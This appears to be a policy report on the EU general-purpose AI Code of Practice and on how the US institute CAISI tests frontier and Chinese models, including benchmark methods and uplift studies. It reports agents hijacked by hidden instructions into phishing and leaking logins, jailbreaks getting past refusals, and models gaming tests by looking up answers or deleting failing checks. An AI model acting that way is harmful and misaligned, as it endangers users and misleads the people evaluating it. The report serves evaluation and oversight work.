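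Evaluators should also get, "as appropriate", the version of the model with the fewest safeguards and technical details such as its internal activity and raw outputs. A company and its evaluators could easily disagree about what is appropriate. The company also appoints the evaluators, so the Federation of American Scientists' complaint about developers choosing their own assessors applies here too. The first draft named the EU AI Office as a possible tester, but the final appendix on outside evaluation mentions it only as a source of help for smaller companies, so the Office's staff will mostly read about the tests in the company's report.

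After release, companies must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including to a version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer. Companies may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules of conduct, and they can't normally delay publication for more than 30 business days. The details NIST has made public about its agreements include no comparable right for testers to publish.

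### Did companies have too much influence?

The companies had better access to the chairs than most participants did. With nearly 1,000 participants across four groups, a meeting could easily have had 250 people in it. In a two-hour meeting of that size, each person would have had less than half a minute to speak. A developer in a provider workshop had a much better chance to explain why a clause would not work and to answer the chairs' questions.

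Several organisations thought the text was getting weaker. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, judged the third draft's safeguards "considerably diluted from the first draft", with fewer risks in scope and less protection for whistleblowers. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), which sat in three of the working groups, objected to how little companies would have to disclose publicly. CEPIC, a trade body for picture agencies, complained in *From Bad to Worse* (2025) that the draft overwhelmingly favoured AI developers over creators.

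Changes between the drafts and the final text partly support these critics. The second draft tied companies' protection of unreleased models to a published benchmark for stopping well-resourced criminals and insiders. The final chapter lets each company define its own security goal, although the company must still cover outside attackers and insiders and put listed protections or equivalents in place. The first draft required companies to explain when a release would need input or authorisation from outsiders such as the EU AI Office. The July 2025 version requires them only to describe whether and how such input influences their decisions, and drops the reference to authorisation.

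The Code's protection of fundamental rights also became weaker during drafting. The third draft moved several risks to rights into an optional category, on the grounds that other parts of the AI Act and laws such as the General Data Protection Regulation were better suited to dealing with them. In *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), the Center for Democracy and Technology argued that existing laws do not deal adequately with the risks to rights that come from the models themselves. In the final chapter, companies have to consider risks to rights when they list possible risks, but these are not among the four risks that every signatory must assess.

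This evidence does not prove that company lobbying caused the changes. The chairs wrote in their final statement that they had faced "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints". They said that gaps remained in legal protection for whistleblowers and asked the EU AI Office to set up a dedicated reporting channel. This suggests that they still cared about protecting whistleblowers but had reached the limits of what a voluntary code could do.

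The companies also lost several arguments. The submission in the German lobby register asked the chairs to take harmful manipulation off the list of main risks, but they kept it there. It also asked them to remove qualifications for evaluation teams, such as a doctorate, but they kept these as examples, alongside published work or three years' relevant experience. Above all, outside evaluation stayed mandatory by default. The Ada Lovelace Institute criticized the third draft but welcomed changes that made it harder for companies to exempt themselves. *Feedback on the Third Draft of the GPAI CoP*, from the German think tank cep, argued instead that the chairs had severely restricted external audits, to the advantage of dominant firms that can more easily audit themselves.

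Companies did not all want the same thing from the Code. Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, worried that weaker transparency requirements would hurt smaller organisations, as it explained in *EU AI Act* (2025). Tech trade bodies still saw "serious issues" in the third draft and called its outside assessments burdensome, according to Slaughter and May's *AI Act's new GPAI Code out finally*. Complaints from both sides do not show that the result was fair, since a text that favours one side can still disappoint it.

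The workshops had some value because developers know things about their own work that the chairs needed to hear. The best example in the lobbying submission is about a report on each planned model, due four weeks after the company notified the Commission about it. The submission points out that training would usually still be under way then, so the company would be forecasting risks before it had run the most useful tests. The most similar deadline in the final chapter is for confirming the company's general safety framework, which it can sensibly write before a model is finished. This change made the Code more workable without obviously reducing safety.

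Other industry arguments depended less on inside knowledge. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents leading developers, argues in its *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) that outside assessments can complement internal ones but not replace them, because internal teams know their systems so well. That is reasonable, but it is not a reason to avoid requiring both. The shortage of qualified assessors was also publicly known, and companies could help end it by hiring more of them. Soder and Oueslati expected a mandatory rule to create the missing market for outside assessments.

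On balance, the drafts support a limited version of the charge. Companies had privileged access, and the chairs loosened the text in several places where developers had reason to want it looser, but they held firm on the measure that companies resisted most strongly. It is hard to establish whether the workshops caused any particular change, because the meeting rules kept speakers anonymous. At least one outside group did not feel shut out. The consumer organisation BEUC welcomed the chairs' openness and constructive approach in *Feedback to third draft of the AI Act's Code of Practice* (2025).

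### Who signed and who refused

Some 26 companies were among the first to sign, as Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews on 1 August. By September 2026, the list on the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* had 21 companies that had signed the whole Code:

- large American firms: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and ServiceNow
- other developers, many of them European: AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Mistral AI, Open Hippo, Pleias and WRITER

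It listed xAI separately, as a signatory of the safety chapter only. The total is hard to reconcile with an earlier count, because the newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026) had reported a higher figure of 29 signatories that February. The Commission warns that new names can take time to appear, but that would not explain a fall. The leading American signatories and Mistral are all still listed.

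Meta is the most prominent company to refuse to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. The lobbying submission on the third draft had made much the same complaint, so the later changes evidently did not satisfy everyone who shared it. xAI said it supported AI safety but thought other parts of the Code would harm innovation, and it called the copyright chapter an overreach. xAI therefore has to show another way that it meets the Act's requirements on transparency and copyright.

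No Chinese developer is on the list. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compares the Code's rules on outside evaluation with the practices of eight leading developers. Four of the eight, Meta and the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, have not signed the safety chapter. All four have released open-weight models.

The five companies with announced testing agreements in the United States have all signed at least the Code's safety chapter. Amazon has signed the Code without announcing an American agreement, and Meta has neither signed the Code nor announced an agreement. So the Code brought in few leading developers that were not already cooperating with a government tester. But it added public written commitments, which the American agreements lack.

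### What a company gains by signing

The AI Act applies to companies whether or not they sign the code. Signing gives them a way to show that they comply, and the Commission promises signatories less paperwork, more legal certainty and more trust. Companies that don't sign can expect more numerous and more detailed requests for information, according to Commission guidelines that Christoph describes.

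If the EU AI Office asks a signatory how it tested a model for hacking ability, the company can explain how it followed the relevant part of the Code. A company that has not signed is free to choose a different method, but it has more work to do, because it must describe that method and argue that it satisfies the Act.

The Act reserves a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume a company complies, for companies that follow harmonised standards, which are formal European technical standards. Signatories of the Code therefore still have to show that they are doing what they agreed to do. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, writes that signatories enjoy this presumption too, but that is stronger than what the Commission promises.

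The incentive only works if officials actually treat the two groups differently. Christoph thinks doing so visibly would give more companies a reason to sign. It might still not persuade Meta, which has plenty of lawyers to answer questions and may prefer extra requests to commitments it dislikes. A small developer would probably find the same requests much harder to handle.

### The signatories' taskforce

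After companies agreed to the Code, parts of it were still unclear. In early February 2026, *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* reported that the EU AI Office had set up and was chairing a taskforce of signatories to help companies apply the Code consistently. The taskforce had met four times by July.

Much of its work has been on parts of the safety chapter that leave room for judgement. At the third meeting, members discussed how to forecast when models will reach more dangerous levels of capability and how to identify ways a model might manipulate people, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*. Signatories have to include capability forecasts in their frameworks, but may choose their own methods and express the forecasts as ranges or probabilities.

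The fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, discussed the "marginal-risk" clauses in some companies' frameworks, which cover what a company may do if a competitor releases a potentially unsafe system. The company could argue that its own model adds little to an existing danger, and release it. If several companies reasoned this way, each could use the others' releases to justify lowering its own standards. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) reports that the office's representatives said companies should use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. The representatives also explained how studying how people use a released model can reveal risks that earlier tests missed. On copyright, they went over what companies must tell rights holders about the programs that collect training data from websites.

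CADE's summaries describe discussions and advice but do not mention any company changing its framework as a result. A statement that a clause is for exceptional cases also does not specify who decides what is exceptional.

The European Commission has also published research on how to interpret the Code. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines the commitment on who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. It combines legal analysis with practices from other safety-critical industries and ends with a checklist for dividing four kinds of responsibility, from owning a risk to checking that others have managed it. It was published on 28 October 2026, almost 15 months after the first companies signed that commitment.

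## How the US institute tests models and what it has found

To test a model, the US institute's staff turn a general worry, such as whether the model could help someone attack a power company, into tasks they can score. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a 21-page report on an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai, explains their procedure most fully. The staff have published much less about the American models that companies lend them before release. Most of their public figures for American models come from tables that use those models as a baseline for Chinese ones.

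### Choosing what to test

NIST says the institute's remit covers both risks to national security and the state of international competition. When staff tested GLM-5.2, they measured its hacking ability to assess security risks, and its skill in software engineering, science and mathematics mainly to assess competition. They also checked whether the model refuses dangerous requests and whether an outsider could hijack it while it worked as an agent. An agent is a model that acts through tools, for example by reading a user's email and sending replies. An attacker can try to hijack an agent by hiding instructions in a message it will read.

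Most of the published results on dangerous abilities are about hacking, probably because it is easy to score: testers can see whether an attack on a test machine worked. To check instructions for growing a pathogen, they would need a laboratory and a strong justification for the experiment. CAISI therefore measured only whether GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions and in how much detail, not whether its answers were right. A model that gave detailed but wrong answers would look as dangerous on this test as one that gave detailed, correct ones.

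Staff then need a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. For hacking they used ExploitBench, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built from 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that repairs it. It must then write the most powerful exploit it can, meaning a program that takes advantage of the flaw. The model earns up to 16 "flags" per flaw, for results ranging from crashing V8 to running any code the attacker likes. Its score is the percentage of available flags it collects, so it can score fairly well without ever taking over a machine.

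The institute's own CTF-Archive-Diamond is stricter, and a model gets no credit for nearly solving a puzzle. It consists of 285 difficult "capture the flag" puzzles from a training platform at Arizona State University. The player must usually break into a program to find a hidden piece of text.

A developer may have trained its model on public tasks like these, deliberately or not, in which case the model can recall an answer instead of working it out. The institute therefore keeps some benchmarks private, including PortBench, which requires a model to rewrite a command-line program in a different programming language and then runs hidden tests on the result. This secrecy also stops outsiders from checking whether the tasks are fair. In May 2026, the institute had promised a full description of PortBench but had not yet published it.

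### Running the model

Staff run the downloaded weights of a Chinese open-weight model on cloud servers they control rather than use the developer's online service, which might have extra filters or different settings. For GLM-5.2, they chose a slightly compressed version because it seemed to be the one Z.ai offers customers. To check that they had set the model up properly, they also reran two tests for which Z.ai had published scores, and got matching results.

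For longer tasks, the model needs tools, which it commonly uses in a loop. The model proposes a command, ordinary software runs it and returns the output, and the model generates its next step from that output. The institute runs these loops with Inspect, the British institute's evaluation software, and limits how much text a model may process on each task. In its test of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) allowed one million tokens for each capture-the-flag puzzle, counting some kinds of token more heavily than others.

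Testers must also decide what to do about safeguards. American companies usually train their models to refuse some requests and put separate filters around them. CAISI tested these safeguards with the filters on, to match what the public gets. When it measured what models could do, it used versions of the American models with the filters off, but left the trained refusals in place in every model. A low ability score could therefore mean that a model refused to try. Refusals probably had little effect on GLM-5.2's hacking score, because the model never refused in a separate check on ten ExploitBench tasks.

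Finally, staff pick models to compare it with, and their choice can decide the headline, as the DeepSeek results show.

### Why a weak set-up understates ability

Completing a task shows that a model can do it, but a failure may be due to the tools, the instructions or the time limit. Suppose a model must complete 32 steps to break into a company's network. If good tools let it complete each step 98 percent of the time, it will complete the whole attack in about 52 percent of attempts (0.98^32). If a clumsy terminal that cuts off long outputs lowers the rate for each step to 95 percent, it will complete the attack in only about 19 percent (0.95^32). A tester using that terminal would underestimate how often a criminal with better tools could succeed.

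Testers can also underestimate a model by giving it too few attempts, since an attacker can keep trying. In July 2026, testers gave Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, ten tries at a simulated attack of that length, and it finished once. If its true success rate is 10 percent, a single attempt would fail 90 percent of the time, and ten attempts would all fail about 35 percent of the time.

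Test set-up can affect the institute's own results. GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 percent lower on mathematics until staff used an instruction from Z.ai about how to lay out the answer, which has nothing to do with mathematical skill. CAISI warns that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of real software bugs, tend to be lower than other testers' scores, probably because of differences in instructions, tools and token limits. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 percent on ExploitBench in the July report but 24 percent in a joint American and British comparison two weeks later. Chance could just about explain the gap, though a change in the set-up may have contributed.

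This matters most for Chinese models, because staff can't ask the developers' engineers for advice. If the staff's comparisons are biased, they probably make Chinese models look somewhat weaker than they are.

### Error bars and a common scale

GLM-5.2 solved 39.3 percent of the 285 capture-the-flag puzzles. The standard error, the usual measure of how much a score might vary by chance, is √(0.393 × 0.607 / 285), or about 2.9 percentage points, which matches CAISI's figure. Two standard errors either way gives a range of roughly 34 to 45 percent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 48.4 percent, so it is probably better at these puzzles. On FrontierScience, a set of difficult science questions, GLM-5.2's 74.5 percent and the 79.0 percent of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 are too close to separate with confidence. These error estimates cover only chance variation and don't account for flaws in how a test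 was set up.

To combine many benchmarks into one number, the institute borrows item response theory from school testing, where it lets examiners compare pupils and questions at the same time. Each model i has an ability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ. The chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time, and one whose ability is one unit above it succeeds about 73 percent of the time. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the record of successes and failures. Staff give each subject equal weight and convert the abilities to a scale like the one used to rate chess players, on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten.

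On this scale, CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 and GPT-5.5 at 1260. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds of solving a task by 10^(460/400), or about 14. On a task that V4 Pro would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time. OpenAI's smaller GPT-5.4 mini scored 749, but its range of uncertainty (703 to 795) overlaps V4 Pro's (772 to 828), so their order is uncertain.

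A single number is convenient for a busy official, but using one means assuming that models differ along one scale from weak to strong, which is only roughly true. For example, GLM-5.2 matched an American model from December 2025 overall, but matched one from February 2026 on hacking.

### From joint tests with Britain to DeepSeek

In late 2024, the US institute published its first model evaluations, reports on two American models that it and the British institute had jointly tested before release: an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Since then, every assessment of a particular company's models in NIST's list of the institute's news has covered Chinese models.

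The series began on 30 September 2025 with three DeepSeek models: R1, an update called R1-0528, and V3.1. Staff compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks, some public and some the institute had built with universities and other agencies. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model beat V3.1, the best DeepSeek model, on almost every benchmark. In software and hacking, it led by more than 20 percent of tasks. One American model also cost 35 percent less on average for similar work.

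The security results were worse for DeepSeek. Agents running on R1-0528, its most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely to follow an attacker's hidden instructions as agents running on leading American models. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and passed on users' login details. When testers used a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get past refusals, R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

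Commerce Secretary Lutnick summed up the report as proof that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". Whether that is true depends a good deal on which American model is compared. In a table that CAISI published that December, V3.1 beat gpt-oss, the only American open-weight model in the comparison, on six of eight benchmarks, losing only on the two hacking ones. It also beat Opus 4 on both mathematics tests and, very narrowly, on graduate-level science questions. GPT-5 led V3.1 on all eight, by 73.5 percent to 40.0 on one set of hacking puzzles but by less than a point on general knowledge. American models were the best available for hacking and coding, but a company that needed to run a model on its own servers could not have used GPT-5. For most subjects, it would have found V3.1 stronger than gpt-oss, although gpt-oss is much smaller.

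In the political part of the evaluation, staff counted how often models repeated inaccurate or misleading claims favoured by the Chinese Communist Party. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many as the American ones. Foreign influence is within the institute's remit, and the result would be useful to a firm building a news service. But a test built around one government's claims is bound to make models from other countries look better, and it has little to do with whether a model is safe to connect to a company's email.

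The December table came from an evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model. CAISI judged it the most capable Chinese model at its release but only a modest improvement on V3.1. It solved 40.0 percent of the same hacking puzzles, matching V3.1, but beat GPT-5 on one mathematics test, 93.1 percent to 91.8. Staff also asked a larger set of political questions in four languages. The model agreed with about 26 percent of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7 percent in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic, so an English-only test would have missed most of this agreement.

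### Who should choose the tasks?

DeepSeek itself raised the most serious challenge to the institute's choice of tasks. When it released V4 Pro in 2026, it published results that put the model about level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. CAISI tested V4 Pro in April and reported on 1 May that it was closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. Both comparisons could be accurate because they used different tasks.

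The institute has more reason than a developer to call its tests neutral, because its staff committed to a list of benchmarks before they saw any results. A developer can leave out the tests on which its product did badly. The staff also included tasks that DeepSeek probably could not have trained on. On PortBench, DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 44 percent and Opus 4.6 scored 60 percent, while on the public SWE-Bench Verified the two were only five points apart.

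V4 Pro's score dropped from 74 percent on the public test to 44 percent on the private one, PortBench. The drop does not really show that V4 Pro had seen the public bugs in training, because GPT-5.4 mini's score fell by a similar amount, from 73 to 41 percent, and nobody has suggested that OpenAI's model had memorised the public test. PortBench may just be a harder test that separates strong models from middling ones.

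The cost comparison is easier to criticise. CAISI excluded American models that did much worse than V4 Pro on public tests or cost much more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of the seven benchmarks that staff could compare, ranging from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive. This helps someone choosing between those two models, but it is weak evidence about Chinese and American prices in general. Officials had reported the previous September that DeepSeek cost more, so CAISI's decision to publish a result that went against that message suggests it was not only trying to flatter American companies.

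The GLM-5.2 report, which staff completed on 8 July, contains the fullest set of scores. The table includes Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. The figures are percentages.

| Benchmark | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (hacking) | 57.2 | 40.7 | 38.1 | 21.4 | not given |
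| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 65.6 | 70.5 | 48.4 | 39.3 | 32 (estimated) |
| PortBench (software, private) | 80.1 | 78.0 | 60.7 | 41.7 | 43.8 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software, public) | 89.6 | 81.0 | 87.1 | 75.3 | 73.6 |
| FrontierScience (science) | 83.0 | 79.0 | 79.5 | 74.5 | 73.5 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 92.9 | 95.5 | 90.9 | 91.4 | 90.4 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 99.5 | 100.0 | 97.1 | 98.6 | 97.1 |

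The mathematics test is no longer useful for ranking models this strong, since all five get nearly everything right. Most of the information is in the first three rows, and institute staff designed or selected the tasks in two of them, so their choices strongly influence how far behind China appears to be. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was roughly between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI replied that on its private software test, the model was well below even the older Opus 4.6.

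### How far behind Chinese models are at hacking

Hacking is the area where a gap between countries matters most for safety, because anyone can remove a strong open-weight model's refusals once it is released. GLM-5.2's refusals were already inconsistent. It refused most of the 30 requests in which testers stated a malicious purpose, and jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But when testers asked it to develop exploits without stating a malicious purpose, it complied every time. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. None of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on it, but when an automated system kept generating new ones, they succeeded sooner than they did against the American closed models.

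A week after Moonshot made Kimi K3 available, the American and British institutes published a joint test of its hacking ability. Moonshot planned to release the weights by 27 July 2026, and the results came out on 23 July, so network defenders had at least a few days' warning. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a smaller set of tests than usual because of how the model was hosted. (UK AISI is the British institute, which now has "Security" in its name instead of "Safety".)

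The main new test was The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours to break through. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It finished once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models finished six and seven times. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32 percent but never managed to run arbitrary code on the target, which the leading models did for about 20 of the 41 flaws.

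Kimi K3 succeeded in one in ten attempts, and UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended business networks on its own once someone had given it access. They also cautioned against reading too much into this, because the simulated network has no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a deliberately built route to the end. Such an easy target overstates how much damage a model would cause in a real company, although running the model with a weak set-up may understate what it can do.

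Z.ai released GLM-5.3 three weeks later, on 14 August. On 17 September the US institute published its finding that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model at hacking, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, and also ran their own tests. In their simulations, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time and never got past Claude's. Anthropic stands to gain from that comparison, but the paper's results on GLM-5.3's hacking ability agree with the institute's.

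In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, UK AISI independently estimated that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, down from a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The US institute's comparison of GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6 implies a gap of about four months, at the low end of the UK range. The US institute's better-known figure of eight months for V4 Pro covers all subjects, so the shorter figure is more useful for planning the defence of a hospital network.

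### More than 40 evaluations and a handful of reports

By 5 May 2026 the institute had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to NIST, including some of leading models that were still unreleased. The total covers tests before and after release and "other research". NIST does not explain what counts as one evaluation, so the 2025 DeepSeek report, which covered three models, could count as one or three.

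The public has seen few of these assessments. By that date the institute had published about five reports on particular models, or roughly one for every eight assessments: the two with the British institute in 2024, and those on DeepSeek's first three models, Kimi K2 Thinking and V4 Pro. In June 2026 the Office of Senator Budd (2026) asked the White House to let the institute keep publishing, after press reports that officials had told it to stop. The institute published three more assessments between July and September, all of Chinese models.

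The comparison tables give readers a little information about American models. The report on GLM-5.2, for example, includes Mythos Preview's score on ExploitBench with that model's filters off, which an ordinary customer could not have measured. But these scores are a poor substitute for a full evaluation because they leave out what the testers thought the model could do for an attacker, what they advised the company to change, and whether the company made those changes.

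The unpublished reports also make the published ones harder to judge. If outsiders could compare the institute's private findings on ten American models with what happened once the public used those models, they could work out how often its tests had missed something. NIST writes that many AI evaluations do not state precisely what they measured, "much less whether the measurements are valid". Outsiders can assess this for the GLM-5.2 report, which describes its tasks and settings in detail, but not for the unpublished reports.

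Some secrecy is reasonable, because a description of how a tester got a model to design a weapon would help people who want to build one, and companies would hesitate to share unreleased models with an institute that published everything. But scores and methods are less sensitive, and the institute publishes both for Chinese models that also have dangerous abilities.

### Fixes that followed testing

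The fixes that OpenAI and Anthropic described in 2025 are still the clearest evidence that American testing has made products safer. OpenAI's fix to ChatGPT Agent is the stronger case because it removed a danger to actual customers.

Both accounts come from companies that benefit from appearing cooperative, but admitting that outsiders broke its product can also hurt a company, and neither had to do so. The accounts don't show whether the companies' own staff would soon have found the same flaws. Less evidence has been published since then. NIST wrote in May 2026 that its agreements were "driving voluntary product improvements", but gave no example. Some fixes may have gone unreported, particularly if the flaw concerned weapons.

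Published evaluations could also push Chinese developers to improve their models, if only to avoid embarrassment. Less than a year after its harsh report on DeepSeek, the institute found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking better than the other Chinese open-weight models it had tested. But no evidence links the improvement to the institute's criticism, and Z.ai has its own reasons to want secure agents.

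### Work with other agencies and with Scale AI

The institute's staff can ask government experts in the TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) Taskforce whether a model's answer about a weapon would really help someone. An agency with classified knowledge of how weapons programmes fail can spot an answer that would get someone past a real obstacle and that a general chemist might miss. The taskforce's results reach the public only indirectly, if at all, so the public has no good way to tell how much it has improved the tests.

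In February 2025 the institute and Scale AI, a company that builds tests and evaluation tools, announced a research partnership. Their first benchmark, DualChem, came out on 28 October 2026. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the government chose chemistry as the subject. Experts assembled 600 questions on topics such as designing molecules and making compounds, and evaluators with doctoral-level knowledge reviewed them.

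Earlier chemistry tests mostly used plainly harmful requests. DualChem's questions are ambiguous because the same process could make a medicine or a poison. The benchmark tests whether models know the chemistry and whether they can tell legitimate requests from harmful ones, since refusing every synthesis question would make a model useless to chemists and answering them all might help a poisoner.

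Scale tested about 30 frontier models on it. They generally answered around half the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67 percent, or some 400 of the 600. The models often disagreed with the experts about how serious a question was, and even when they recognised that an answer could be misused, they usually gave it. Madhu Sehwag, Scale's research lead, told FedScoop that she had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but they did not.

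Scale keeps the questions private so that developers can't train on them. Max Fenkell, its head of policy, said the company could build similar tests "over and over again" in any field the government cared about, an offer that also promotes Scale's business. The government gets expertise that the institute would struggle to hire, but it also becomes dependent on a contractor whose customers may include the companies whose models are being tested.

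Sehwag said the researchers also wanted to study uplift, meaning how much a novice gains from using a model. Accuracy is only indirect evidence of uplift. A model could answer 67 percent of the questions correctly and still be of little help to a novice who could have found the same answers in a library, or who lacks the skill to apply them. To measure uplift directly, researchers would have to give the same task to novices with and without the model and compare how far each group got.

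## How test results become standards and shared methods

On 24 November 2026 the US institute's staff issued a draft on how to measure uplift. The draft is not binding, so any effect on companies depends on who adopts it, which could be other testers, a standards body, a government buyer or a legislature.

### From a finding to a legal duty

Testers have found models scoring well without solving the task, for instance by looking up answers online or deleting the checks they were failing. NIST has published a paper on the problem.

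Institutes can turn test findings into guidance for other testers. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), published by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, institutes from several countries advise testers to cut off internet access where a task does not need it, isolate the test machine, and search the records of each run for cheating. Testers face no penalty for ignoring this advice, but their scores may be misleading if they do.

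To turn this advice into a technical standard, a standards body would have to agree on wording exact enough for an outsider to check whether a tester had complied. Fort (2024) explains in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* that such bodies are usually led by industry, decide by consensus, and issue voluntary standards. But lawmakers can make a standard binding by referring to it in a regulation, and a tester who then left internet access on might be breaking the law.

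Standards bodies are slow. Fort notes that ISO and IEC, the two main international ones, typically revise a standard every five years, though a committee may reopen one sooner. On that timetable, a standard written around the best models of November 2023 would come up for revision in November 2028. ISO and IEC also charge for most of their standards, while NIST publishes its guidance for free.

Companies worry about voluntary guidance because lawmakers may copy it. The software trade association SIIA raised this concern about AI 800-1, the US institute's early draft on managing the risk that people misuse a model. SIIA wrote that lawmakers increasingly treat NIST's recommendations as a baseline, and feared that lawmakers would turn them into regulation without allowing for how hard they are to carry out. SIIA's members benefit commercially from undemanding recommendations, but the prediction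 is plausible because legislators with little technical help have few other texts to borrow from.

### How an uplift study works

The November draft is NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). NIST also uses "uplift" for harmless effects, such as gains in workers' productivity. AI safety institutes worry about uplift that lets a novice complete a step towards a weapon when he would have failed without the model.

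In an uplift study, researchers randomly give some participants access to the model and put the rest in a comparison group without it, because people who choose to use a model may already be more skilled. The result depends heavily on what the comparison group may use. The international network's members describe the usual baseline as the "status quo", such as an internet search. If the comparison group has no internet at all, researchers will credit the model with everything a search engine could have supplied. If researchers instead give that group last year's model, to find out what the new one adds, they will probably measure a smaller effect. An official who reads only that a model gave "12 points of uplift" can't tell which comparison the researchers made. Some people in the comparison group may also secretly use a chatbot at home, which would make the model under test look less helpful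 than it is.

Small studies can easily miss a real effect. Suppose that 12 of 50 novices succeed at a task with a model, and 6 of 50 succeed with only a search engine. The success rates are 24 and 12 percent, and the standard error of the difference is √(0.24 × 0.76 / 50 + 0.12 × 0.88 / 50), or about 7.6 percentage points. A range of two standard errors either way runs from −3 to +27 points, so the model may have made no difference. With 200 people in each group and the same success rates, the range would be about 4 to 20 points, which would be fairly strong evidence that the model had helped.

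A company that ran the smaller study could truthfully announce "no statistically significant uplift" from a model that had doubled the novices' success rate. Readers therefore need the range as well as the conclusion, the number of participants, what each group could use and the exact version of the model. Registering the study plan before collecting data also helps, because it keeps researchers from choosing the most convenient measure of success afterwards.

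*RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 people who work on such randomised controlled trials (RCTs). The emerging solutions it reports include standard task libraries and numbered versions of test software, which would make it easier for one team to repeat another's study.

Any company, university or government can already use NIST's draft, although NIST is still taking comments. It may interest other institutes because the international network left uplift studies out of its own guidance in July 2026 and referred readers to suggestions from RAND, a research organisation. A draft can also influence other work before it is final, as when the network's members based that guidance on AI 800-2, an earlier American document, while still citing its first public draft.

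### The institute's earlier guidance

AI 800-2 covers automated benchmarks, in which software scores the answers. The institute issued it on 30 January 2026 and took comments for 60 days. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes AI 800-2's main audience as technical staff who evaluate AI for a developer, a customer or an outside tester. It also explains that the recommended practices reflect the institute's experience evaluating frontier models with American companies. Most of those evaluations are unpublished, so guidance is one of the few ways outsiders can benefit from them without learning company secrets.

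NIST AI 800-3, a companion document on statistics, distinguishes a model's accuracy on one fixed benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. If a model always gets the same 60 of 100 questions right, its accuracy on that benchmark is exactly 60 percent. But a hospital that wants to know how the model will do on new questions has to estimate from those 100, with a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or 4.9 percentage points. If two models' benchmark scores differ by three points, the hospital may be unable to tell which would do better on new questions, even when the difference on the benchmark itself is clear.

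The guidance from autumn 2026 is mostly about agents. Hale (2026) reports in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* that NIST, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and a centre in the National Security Agency issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents while an organisation trains or evaluates highly capable agents. The practices focus on agents that work for a long time with little supervision, especially unreleased models and those with reduced safeguards. Institute testers handle such models, so the advice is relevant to them as well as to developers.

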